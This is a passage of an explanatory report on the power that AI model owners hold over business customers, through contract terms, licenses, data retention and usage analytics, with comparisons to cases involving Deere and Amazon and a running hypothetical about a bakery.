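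Doctors' representatives had less influence. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued, with changes that included removing one drug from the list. Federal law may impose other limits, because a state can waive only its own rules. A law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

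The agreements settle many questions that an ordinary contract leaves open, but they bind only the companies that signed them. If Nolla rented its model, the model owner would probably fall under the exception that lets Nolla share patients' data with technical suppliers acting strictly on its behalf. That exception would not require the owner to keep offering the version that doctors had spent months checking.

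### Tractors that farmers own but could not fully repair

John Deere has supplied software for farmers' own equipment for decades, which makes its record the longest of those considered here. Farmers who use its large tractors still decide what to plant and when, so this isn't AI-run production. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2025), filed jointly with Illinois and Minnesota, describes how small computers took over functions that were once mechanical. To replace one of these computers, or certain sensors and valves, a technician must download code from Deere and install it with a special software tool.

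Deere's dealers got the full version of the tool. Farmers and independent mechanics could rent a weaker version for $3,160 a year, but it couldn't reprogram the computers and gave no access to Deere's database of known faults and solutions. A farmer whose machine broke at harvest might have the right part and know how to fit it, yet still have to wait for a dealer.

The FTC alleged that Deere had used the tool to gain an illegal monopoly. Dealers did all the repairs that required the full version and, according to the complaint, charged more for them than competition would have allowed. They also used more of Deere's own parts, which added to the company's profits. Farmers couldn't easily switch brands, because a new large tractor or combine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and they could lose the data their old machines generated.

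Hart and Moore's theory helps explain why owning the tractor wasn't enough. The repair tool was a separate asset, and Deere could keep farmers from using it. A large tractor can last for 20 years or more, and many farmers would have had little idea, when they bought one, how often they would need the tool. The Chicago School would object that Deere gains little by restricting repairs, because buyers who expect expensive repairs will pay less for the tractor, but that holds only if buyers can foresee the repairs.

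On July 8, 2026, the FTC and five states announced a settlement. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, sets out its main terms:

- By the end of 2026, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, at prices that take account of what they can afford.
- It must also offer them new tools that are similar or reasonably necessary for repairs once more than half of its US dealer locations have them.
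- It must tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.
- It must report regularly to the FTC during the order's ten-year term.

The order gains the force of law only when a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. If the judge signs it, no court will rule in this case on whether Deere broke the law.

Farmers had also brought a class action, which Deere agreed to settle for $99 million without admitting wrongdoing. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the judge gave preliminary approval in August. Objections were due by December 4, 2026, and the final hearing is set for January 19, 2027. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a court document that puts the fund at 26 to 53 percent of what farmers were overcharged. If that refers to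 the full $99 million, the overcharges totaled about $190 million to $380 million over eight years, or very roughly $900 to $1,900 for each of more than 200,000 class members.

Farmers will receive less than that on average. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) says that lawyers could take $45 million in fees and another $6 million in expenses. The remaining $48 million would come to about $240 each if everyone filed a claim, and more if some didn't. Each payment depends on how many hours dealers worked on the farmer's machines. Willie Cade, a campaigner for farmers' right to repair, objected in 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* that only Deere has records of those hours. He much preferred the FTC's settlement, which pays farmers nothing but leaves them free to sue.

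Farmers may keep depending on dealers even when they have better repair tools. A *Wired* report quoted by Tsai found that Deere's newer repair service had only about a thousand daily users after a year. Some farmers may prefer dealers, others may not know about the service, and the service didn't yet offer everything dealers had.

A business that rents AI is in some ways more exposed than these farmers, because a rented model stops when its owner stops serving it, while a working tractor keeps running even if Deere does nothing. But changing AI supplier usually costs far less than replacing a tractor. The closest match to Deere's case would be a bakery that had downloaded a model's weights but could repair its ordering system only with tools the developer reserved for approved consultants.

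### A marketplace that competes with its merchants

Amazon runs a marketplace for outside merchants and also sells goods there itself, so it can see which products do well and then offer them. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu tracked about 164,000 products that only outside merchants were selling in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell 3 percent of them, mostly popular products with good reviews. It was less likely to start selling products that required more effort from merchants to build up sales.

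Zhu and Liu then compared merchants whose products Amazon had entered with similar merchants it had left alone. The affected merchants became less inclined to expand on the marketplace, while customers bought more of the products and paid less for shipping. An entry rate of three percent in ten months is modest, but the risk was highest for the most successful products, which merchants have most reason to develop. *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (2022), a later study by Gregory Crawford and colleagues, looked at home and kitchen goods in Germany and found a pattern that fitted an effort to attract shoppers better than an effort to take merchants' profits.

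Neither study could show what information Amazon used. Anyone could see a product's reviews and sales rank, so Amazon might have made the same choices without merchants' private data. The European Commission had the legal power to examine Amazon's internal records. In November 2020 it took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business had access to very large amounts of merchants' private data, including orders and revenues, and that automated systems used the data to adjust Amazon's own offers.

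Amazon disputed this, and the case ended in December 2022 without a finding that it had broken the law. Instead, Amazon made a binding promise not to use merchants' private data in its competing retail business. The promise covers automated systems as well as employees and lasts until late 2027.

Among businesses that rent an AI model, a software company is more like these merchants than a bakery is, because the model's owner could copy its product more easily. Amazon can often start selling a popular lamp by ordering it from the same factory. A model owner that noticed an ordering agent's success could build its own with a team of engineers, but it would need ovens, shops and staff to compete with a bakery. It would also have less information than Amazon, which processes its merchants' sales. A model owner sees what customers send to its model, but its contracts may restrict how it uses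 that information.

### AI developers in their customers' trades

AI developers have begun to enter the industries they supply, though on a small scale. In December 2025 OpenAI took an ownership stake in Thrive Holdings, a company that buys accounting and IT services firms and introduces AI into their work. OpenAI agreed to place researchers and engineers with those firms. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has bought the coding tool Cursor.

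An accounting firm that rents OpenAI's model may therefore compete with firms in which OpenAI has a stake. That gives OpenAI some reason to favor those firms, depending on the size of its stake. Suppose an independent firm pays OpenAI $10,000 a year to serve a client, and poor service drives the client to a firm owned by Thrive Holdings, which earns $50,000 from the client. With a 10 percent stake, OpenAI would gain $5,000 but lose $10,000 in fees, unless the new firm's use of the model made up the difference. If OpenAI owned the whole business, it would gain a net $40,000. SpaceX owns all of Cursor, so it has a stronger reason to favor its own firm, but only over competing coding tools that rely on xAI's models.

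## Contract texts: what the terms of use let owners decide

The bakery's software company accepts its model supplier's standard contract by clicking a button or sending a first request. Accepting Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, also means accepting a usage policy, a list of supported countries, terms for particular services, a data processing agreement and a price list. Anthropic can change all of these without the customer's signature, though it promises to email customers about changes to most of them.

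The dates of these texts matter because companies revise them often. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms. The OpenAI clauses discussed here come from an earlier edition, dated May 31, 2025 in *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The six passages that ConductAtlas quotes from the current edition match the earlier one. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's terms to June 17, 2025. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the business contract of SpaceX's AI division, date from October 27, 2026. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists six superseded versions of its Gemini API terms from 2025 alone, two of them published ten days apart.

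### What a supplier could do tomorrow

OpenAI and Anthropic give themselves similar powers, but with different notice periods and different grounds for using them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | Not during an agreed term, but OpenAI may decline to renew with 30 days' notice |
| Suspend service at once | For a security risk, a suspected breach by the customer or its users, a legal bar, a large rise in cost, or the loss of a vendor Anthropic needs | For a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or policies, or a security emergency |
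| Raise list prices | 30 days' notice | 14 days' notice |
| Change the terms | 30 days' notice, or none if the law has changed | 30 days' notice for changes OpenAI considers material, none for others |
| Retire or weaken a model | No clause | Notice if the service loses important functions, and a right to leave |
| Ownership of outputs | Customer | Customer |
| Limit on damages | 12 months' fees, with no lost profits | The same, except in cases such as gross negligence |

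Suspension would affect the bakery fastest. Anthropic may suspend all or part of the software company's service if it reasonably believes that the company or anyone using its product has broken Anthropic's rules. If a restaurant used the same software to write fake reviews, Anthropic could suspend the service and stop the bakery's flour orders. OpenAI may first ask the software company to remove the offending user. If OpenAI suspends the whole company in a security emergency, it must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow.

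Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer of a suspension and to restore service once the cause is gone. But the terms don't limit how long a suspension can last, and Anthropic must try to restore service only if the cause can be fixed. A suspension could therefore have the same effect as ending the contract, without the 30 days' notice.

Anthropic may suspend a customer even if nobody has broken a rule, when serving that customer "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services" or when a vendor Anthropic needs stops serving it. If SpaceX switched off Colossus 1, for example, Anthropic could suspend the software company and owe it nothing for the interruption. The cost ground is vaguer and might cover a single customer whose requests had become very expensive to process, or a general rise in chip rents. The contract doesn't show whether or how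 often Anthropic has used this ground.

Neither contract entitles the software company to keep using the model version it has spent a year adapting its instructions to. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but the commercial terms contain no such promise and limit the agreement to the documents they list. The software company could plan around the 60 days but might struggle to claim damages if Anthropic gave it only 20.

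OpenAI's customers can leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but they must decide within five business days of the notice. That leaves little time to test whether the agent still orders the right amount of rye. Leaving could also be expensive for a customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount, because the unpaid part falls due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". It isn't clear that leaving because an update weakened the service would count.

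A price increase can hurt even a customer that intends to leave. Suppose the software company charges the bakery $1,000 a month under a one-year contract and pays OpenAI $300 of that at list prices. If OpenAI tripled its price, the software company's margin would fall from $700 to $100 after two weeks. It would have to change models or lose most of its margin on the bakery until the contract ended. The company can leave Anthropic without notice, so it is less tied to the model owner than to its own customers.

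### What the bakery would be owed

The model owner would probably owe the bakery nothing, because only the software company has a contract with the owner, and OpenAI expressly excludes claims by anyone else. The bakery could claim from the software company, but only on the terms that company had offered.

The software company might not recover much either. Suppose it has paid Anthropic $120,000 over the past year, then loses $50,000 in sales because of an interruption and spends $10,000 on a replacement service. If Anthropic was entitled to suspend the company's access, it owes nothing for these losses. Even if Anthropic broke the contract, the terms rule out compensation for lost revenue and substitute services. The $120,000 cap on liability would hardly matter, because the excluded losses are the ones a customer is most likely to have. The same limits protect the customer if Anthropic sues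 it.

The customer is also responsible for an agent's bad decisions. If an agent orders ten times too much flour, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both make the customer responsible for checking whether the output was fit to use. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add that customers using its own agent features are responsible for what those agents do, including the payments they make, and must supervise them as closely as the possible consequences require. A business that cuts staff because an agent now does the ordering may therefore still need someone to check the agent's work.

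A customer that believes its supplier has cut it off unlawfully must also negotiate informally before arbitration, for 45 days with Anthropic and up to 60 with OpenAI, which may be longer than its business can wait. Either party to Anthropic's contract may ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. OpenAI's exception for such orders covers stopping "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services" and infringement of intellectual property, which are mainly things OpenAI would want to stop. A customer asking a court to restore its access would have a harder case under these terms.

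### Countries, owners and permitted uses

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limit where customers may use their models. OpenAI's terms and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also apply the limit to the customer's own users, so a software company in Stockholm could not offer an agent built on either company's models to a shop in an unsupported country.

Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns the customer. In September 2025 it announced that it would refuse companies controlled from places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The rule covers any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. Anthropic gave mainly security reasons, but it also wanted to stop such companies from training competing models on Claude's answers.

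If a Chinese food group bought 51 percent of the bakery chain, the chain could lose the right to use Claude on the day of the sale, even if its shops, staff and recipes stayed the same. The buyer would have to account for the cost of moving the agent to another model on top of the purchase price. An ownership rule can therefore affect who is willing to buy a business as well as how it operates.

Rules on permitted uses can determine how much of a business AI may run. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025, October 29 version) prohibit automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The 13 areas include employment, credit, insurance and medicine. Under this rule, a bakery could let AI order flour without human review, but clearly could not let it dismiss a baker. It is less clear whether AI could assign Saturday shifts without review, since an hourly worker who loses a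 shift loses income.

If OpenAI took the stricter view, someone at the chain would have to review the rosters of forty shops each week, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes a shop. Many people would want such a rule, and a legislature might pass one. But under a contract, OpenAI writes the rule, is the first to interpret it, and can suspend customers for breaking it.

Owners also restrict their newest models. Google bars customers of its Gemini API from using services marked "Preview" in production. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* set a similar rule for Google's business cloud but exempt a list of models on its agent platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI allows customers to use its test versions at their own risk and may change them without notice. A software company that needs a new model may therefore have to choose between waiting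 and building on a version its supplier can change without warning.

### Products that compete with the owner's

The companies' bans on competition differ in scope. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing AI models. It makes exceptions for customized versions of its own models and for models that sort or classify data, if the customer doesn't distribute them. Google also bans the development of competing models. Anthropic goes further and forbids customers from using its service "to build a competing product or service", with competing models as one example. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* forbade customers from using the service to help develop or provide anything "similar to or competitive with any Service", unless the order form allowed it.

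The difference would matter if the model owner launched its own bakery software. The software company's agent isn't an AI model, so the bans on models would not affect it. Under Anthropic's wording, the agent might become a competing product, even though Anthropic had nothing like it when the software company began work. The terms don't specify whether the ban covers only products that compete at the start or also those that come to compete later.

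A court or arbitrator might well side with the software company. Anthropic's terms permit customers to build products on its models, and a ban that grew with every new Anthropic product would make that permission worth little. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic's customers give up some of that help by agreeing that neither side counts as the drafter. The uncertainty alone could discourage investment, much as Hydari and Muzaffar expect when an agent's owner controls a specialist's access to customers.

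The bans also make it harder for a customer to become a supplier. After two years, the software company has thousands of Claude's answers to questions about flour, prices and rosters, which would be useful for training a small model to replace Claude for this work. The company owns the answers, and Anthropic and OpenAI each assign customers whatever rights they have in their own models' output. But the company can't use the answers as freely as an owner usually could, because training a replacement on them may breach the ban.

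### How large customers get better terms

A large customer can negotiate terms that override the standard ones. In OpenAI's contract, the order form takes precedence over everything else. An order form signed by both sides is also exempt from most later changes to the terms, but an order placed through a web page is not. Anthropic can also agree to different prices, approve a competing product or sign an amendment. The bakery's small software company could ask for the same things, but would have little to offer in return.

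OpenAI's contract for US government buyers shows what such changes look like in practice. In the version that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved on April 30, 2026, OpenAI accepted several terms that ordinary customers don't get:

- It needs the government's consent to reduce the service materially and a signed agreement to change the terms materially.
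- It must refund the unused part of the fee if it discontinues a service.
- It must keep performing the contract during a dispute, and the government can't be forced into arbitration.
- It can't simply suspend an agency for breaking its policies, because such a suspension is subject to the government's procedure for disputes.

The ban on training competing models and the cap on damages remained. The contract attributes some of the changes to procurement law, so the government's bargaining power alone doesn't explain them. They still show that OpenAI can run its service without several of the rights it keeps against smaller customers.

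Private agreements are harder to examine. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) describes a three-year deal between OpenAI and ServiceNow, a large maker of business software. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ServiceNow had made a revenue commitment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who can obtain a remedy when AI causes harm, notes that large business users can have considerable influence over model providers. Standard terms therefore probably exaggerate owners' power over the customers that bring in the most money, and are a better guide to the position of a small firm.

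### Buying a model through a cloud company

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where customers have a second contract to follow. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's commercial terms for customers of Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells access to other companies' models. A bakery software company that uses Claude there must follow both Anthropic's rules and Amazon's. Anthropic (2024) had a separate contract for customers who used Claude through Google Cloud, with the same ban on competing products.

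Buying Claude through Amazon thus gives a second company grounds to stop the agent, without giving the customer a second model. If the software company had accounts with both Amazon and Google, it could keep using Claude after a dispute with one of them, but it would still be subject to Anthropic's rules on both.

The cloud contract can still be worth having. A company that already spends millions with Amazon may be able to negotiate terms with it that Anthropic would not offer directly. The company also needs only one set of security checks for several models, which makes it cheaper to try a rival model.

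### Licenses for models anyone can download

The software company could avoid most of these clauses by downloading an open-weight model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes Meta's Llama as free to reuse commercially with some limits, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as having nearly open-source licenses. Each license covers a particular release, so a developer may release later models under different terms.

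| | Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Qwen3 (Alibaba, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Meta's own | MIT, a standard open-source license | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license |
| Who needs permission | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ownership or location | No license for companies based in the European Union | No limit | No limit |
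| Training other models on outputs | Allowed, but a model offered to others must have a name beginning with "Llama" | Allowed | Allowed |
| When the licensor can end it | After any breach | No clause | Only the patent rights, if the user sues over patents |

The limit of 700 million users affects only a few of Meta's largest competitors, while the European exclusion affects many small firms. The exclusion covers models that handle images as well as text, which all the Llama 4 models do. A software company based in Stockholm therefore has no license to build on Llama 4, but a Swedish bakery may use a product that an American company has built on it. This gives American software companies an advantage over Swedish ones, whether or not Meta intended it.

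On paper, the two Chinese licenses give the software company more freedom than any of the American contracts described above. The company can copy the model, change it, sell the result and use the model's answers to train a competing one. It gets no warranty or support. If the company rents chips to run the model, the cloud company's terms apply again.

### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

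Legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that many of these restrictions would hold up in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) begins with copyright, on which software licenses usually rest. US copyright protects only what a human author creates, but a training program sets a model's weights, and the model produces the outputs. If copyright protects neither the weights nor the outputs, the developer has no copyright in them to license.

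The developer can still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website and trains a model on them has no agreement with Anthropic. Even a claim against a customer may fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against the song-lyrics website Genius for this reason. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it could not use its terms of use to stop Google from copying them.

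Henderson and Lemley consider terms that ban competition even weaker than terms that ban harmful uses, because courts have additional reasons to distrust agreements that limit competition. They found that developers had closed accounts for breaching their terms, but that none had sued for damages or a court order to enforce them. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, but acknowledge that developers would have fewer ways to stop harmful uses until legislatures act.

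Parts of this argument have good replies. In 1996 another federal appeals court enforced a license on a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. The buyer had agreed to private use only and then resold the data. The court reasoned that a promise between two parties differs from copyright, which binds everyone. A software company that has clicked to accept Anthropic's terms is in much the same position as that buyer.

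California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts outside Europe, may also allow some such bans. The state treats contracts that keep people from practicing their trade as void, but its Supreme Court held in 2020, in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen*, that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their effect on competition. A developer could argue that a narrow ban on copying its model protects the money it spent on training. A ban on any product that competes with its own would be harder to defend.

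A later ruling supports one step of Henderson and Lemley's argument. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright. The case concerned a picture whose owner named a machine as the only author. The court didn't decide whether a company can have copyright in model weights, which many engineers have worked on, or whether it can restrict the use of outputs by contract.

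The doubts about copyright also don't affect most clauses in the standard contracts. A developer doesn't need copyright to charge for its service, raise its prices, refuse customers from certain countries or stop serving somebody after 30 days. The restrictions most open to challenge are those on what people do with outputs and weights they already have.

This is why enforcement matters much more for downloaded models. If a company with 800 million users had built its products on Llama 4 without permission, Meta could end the license and demand that the company delete the model, but the copy would keep working until the company complied or a court forced it to. Meta would have to find out about the copy and, if the company refused to delete it, persuade a court that the company had accepted the license or that Meta had copyright in the weights.

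If the bakery's software company trained a competing model on Claude's answers, Anthropic could close the company's account immediately, and the company would have to start any legal dispute over the closure. But the company would still have the new model on its own machines. To stop the company from selling it, Anthropic would have to go to an arbitrator or a court and show that the ban on such training is enforceable.

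## Usage data: what owners can see and what they do with it

The bakery's software company orders flour for the station shop by sending a model the shop's hourly sales and stock, the weather forecast and the chain's standing instructions. The contract gives the customer ownership of the model's answer, but the whole exchange passes through the model owner's machines. The type of account and the model determine what the model owner may keep and who may read it.

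### A flour order in the logs

If the software company rents an OpenAI model through the API, automatic filters called classifiers check its requests for signs of misuse. OpenAI may keep the requests, the answers and the classifiers' results in a log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its service or other people. Some features store a separate copy. For example, one that lets software resume a conversation keeps the data until the customer deletes it. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI hasn't trained its models on API data unless the customer agreed.

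Anthropic also deletes most API data within 30 days. But its *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets longer limits for content that its classifiers flag as a violation of its rules: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classifiers' scores. If the bakery's agent asked about rat poison for the storeroom and a classifier wrongly flagged the request, Anthropic could still have it after replacing the model several times.

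Google logs customers' prompts to most of its own models on its business cloud only if its classifiers detect something suspicious. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days and lets authorized employees read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, when an agent checks facts through Google Search, Google also keeps its queries for up to three days, and the customer can't turn this off.

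Consumer accounts have looser rules. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and even then it may train on a whole conversation if they give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required existing users to choose by October 8 if they wanted to keep using Claude.

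| Account | Does the supplier train on the content? | How long it usually keeps the content |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days, longer for some features |
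| Anthropic API | Only with explicit permission | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged |
| Google's business cloud, most Gemini models | Only with permission | A cache for up to 24 hours, or 90 days if flagged |
| Zero-retention accounts | No | Not after the request, with exceptions for law and safety |

If a shop manager pastes last month's margins into her personal ChatGPT account to ask about prices, the consumer terms apply, regardless of what the chain's software company has agreed to. Data sent through free developer access can be just as exposed. In its May 2024 Gemini API terms, Google told non-paying users outside Europe that human reviewers might read their requests and warned them not to send anything confidential.

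### The dispute over zero retention

Under zero data retention, a supplier processes a request and then discards it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to customers they approve, and OpenAI excludes some features, including its hosted agents and file storage. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results, and Google, when it serves OpenAI's models, records how much text a customer processes.

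Anthropic withdrew the option for its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) announced that from June 9 Anthropic would keep all requests to these models for 30 days, even when customers used them through another company's cloud. Anthropic argued that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one will work. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If a classifier flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter would record the access.

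Many businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt them. On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system that would look for patterns of misuse across requests without keeping customers' text, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's rule. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised that it would see only the category and severity of an alert.

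About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can keep the monitored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data, but alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall of 2026. Until then, eligible customers could use the generally available models with zero retention.

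Customers changed a model owner's terms in less than three months, helped by a competitor's better offer. But the largest customers had the most influence. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 companies and consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The temporary exemption in Anthropic's *Covered Models* is for customers' "own internal business applications", so a software company that serves bakeries would need a separate agreement to extend the exemption to them. OpenAI can still withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers if it notifies them in writing.

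### When a court wants the logs

A court can override a company's promise to delete data after 30 days. The New York Times sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, in which the newspaper hoped to find evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, nor did it cover zero-retention API customers, whose conversations OpenAI hadn't stored.

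OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. In October, OpenAI still held some data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team had access to it. Those records may have included a flour order that an American software company sent in June and expected OpenAI to delete by July.

The newspaper eventually got a different set of conversations. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The order covered consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and didn't apply to API customers.

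The plaintiffs in this case wanted evidence about OpenAI, not about the people who wrote the messages. In a lawsuit with a bakery, a competitor or former employee might want the bakery's own records. Storing the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account doesn't prevent its disclosure, because a court can order the customer to produce what it holds.

### How Anthropic studies conversations in bulk

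An owner can learn from conversations before it deletes them. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having analysts read individual chats. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced it, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how an attacker might extract private information from its results, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details. The flour order might become "calculates ingredient orders for a food retailer". Clio also records simple facts, such as the language and the number of turns.
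2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into groups. It picks a starting center for each group, assigns every description to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. Clio discards groups with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
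5. A model writes a summary of each remaining group, and another grades it from 1, for a summary that contains names or locations, to 5, for one with only general details.
6. Clio arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can begin with "writing assistance" and zoom in on help with writing a dark comedy.

These steps protect people's identities better than they protect know-how. If many bakeries correct their Saturday rye orders when the local football team plays at home, a summary of that habit would name nobody and could get the best privacy grade, but it would still be useful to a company planning to sell bakery software. The minimum group size also protects businesses less than it protects individuals. A chain whose forty shops each send one order a day produces 280 requests a week, so only the requirement for a minimum number of users would stop Clio from reporting on that chain alone.

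### Which trades use AI, and for what

Anthropic uses its bulk analysis for a series of public reports called the Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition drew on a single week. It sorted them by what Claude produced and by the occupation that usually does such work.

Computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30 percent of Claude's use but only 4 percent of US jobs. Transport, construction and food preparation are underrepresented. In work-related chats, the most common products are documents and reports (20 percent), explanations (9 percent) and draft emails (7 percent). Work that usually pays more also uses more computing. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and Claude processes about 2.5 times as much text in conversations about marketing managers' tasks as in those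 about editors' tasks.

The data on timing is just as detailed. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. It found that those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

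For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), automated classifiers sorted about a million conversations from consumer accounts, and the researchers didn't read the messages. By mid-2025 more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Writing made up about 40 percent of work-related messages, and mostly meant editing text the user had supplied. Only about 4 percent of all messages concerned programming. The two companies' figures may differ as much because of their products as because of their customers' occupations, since the OpenAI study excluded business accounts and the API.

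Neither study reveals much about AI-run production. People who chat with a model are usually still making the decisions, whereas an agent that runs a business would send its requests through the API. Anthropic does analyze API traffic, but only requests sent to it directly, which excludes the many customers who buy Claude through a cloud company.

### What only the owner knows

The published reports contain averages for broad groups. Anthropic can look at much narrower groups, track them hourly and see which are growing. Each customer sees only its own requests, and a competing developer sees only the traffic to its own models. If three software companies began selling ordering agents to bakeries in the same month, their shared model supplier might be the only company to notice the trend.

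A model owner can learn a good deal about a customer without reading any text. Suppose each bakery's agent uses about $300 worth of API calls a month. If the software company's monthly bill rises from $30,000 to $60,000 in half a year, it has probably gone from about 100 bakeries to 200. Investors would pay for that information, and the model owner has it as soon as it sends the invoice. Zero retention doesn't hide it, because the owner has to measure use to charge for it.

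The owner's information is also incomplete. The owner may see that the agent ordered 200 kilograms of rye flour but not whether the loaves sold, unless the software company includes the result in a later request. If a software company spreads its requests over models from different owners, each owner sees only part of the company's business.

### Enforcing rules, improving models and choosing markets

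Suppliers could use this information to enforce their rules, improve their models, or decide which markets to enter. The evidence is strongest for enforcement. All three companies describe the classifiers, logs and reviews they use to find misuse. Anthropic says it has seen criminals use stolen business accounts, which are hard to detect without records of past activity. Enforcement is a good reason to keep data, but suppliers could use the same logs for other purposes if the rules allowed it.

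The evidence on whether companies use this data to improve their models comes from their own terms. OpenAI and Anthropic openly train on consumer conversations when the user's settings allow it. They promise not to do this with business customers' data, and Anthropic says it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". Breaking these clear public promises would expose the companies to lawsuits.

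The Economic Index shows that Anthropic can identify which kinds of work are growing, but neither its reports nor the three companies' data rules document a supplier using customers' data to decide which markets to enter. A supplier's entry into a customer's market wouldn't prove that it had used such data. For example, it was public knowledge that programmers used AI heavily, so a developer needed no private data to conclude that a coding tool would sell.

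The rules restrict this use less clearly than they restrict training. Google may use its misuse logs "solely" to check for misuse, so planning a product with them would break its terms. Anthropic may anonymize a business customer's data "for research or statistical purposes" if the contract permits it, and keep the result for longer than usual. A count of customers who order baking ingredients could be such a statistic. It is unclear whether this permission lets Anthropic's product managers act on that count.

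### Know-how that no contract prices

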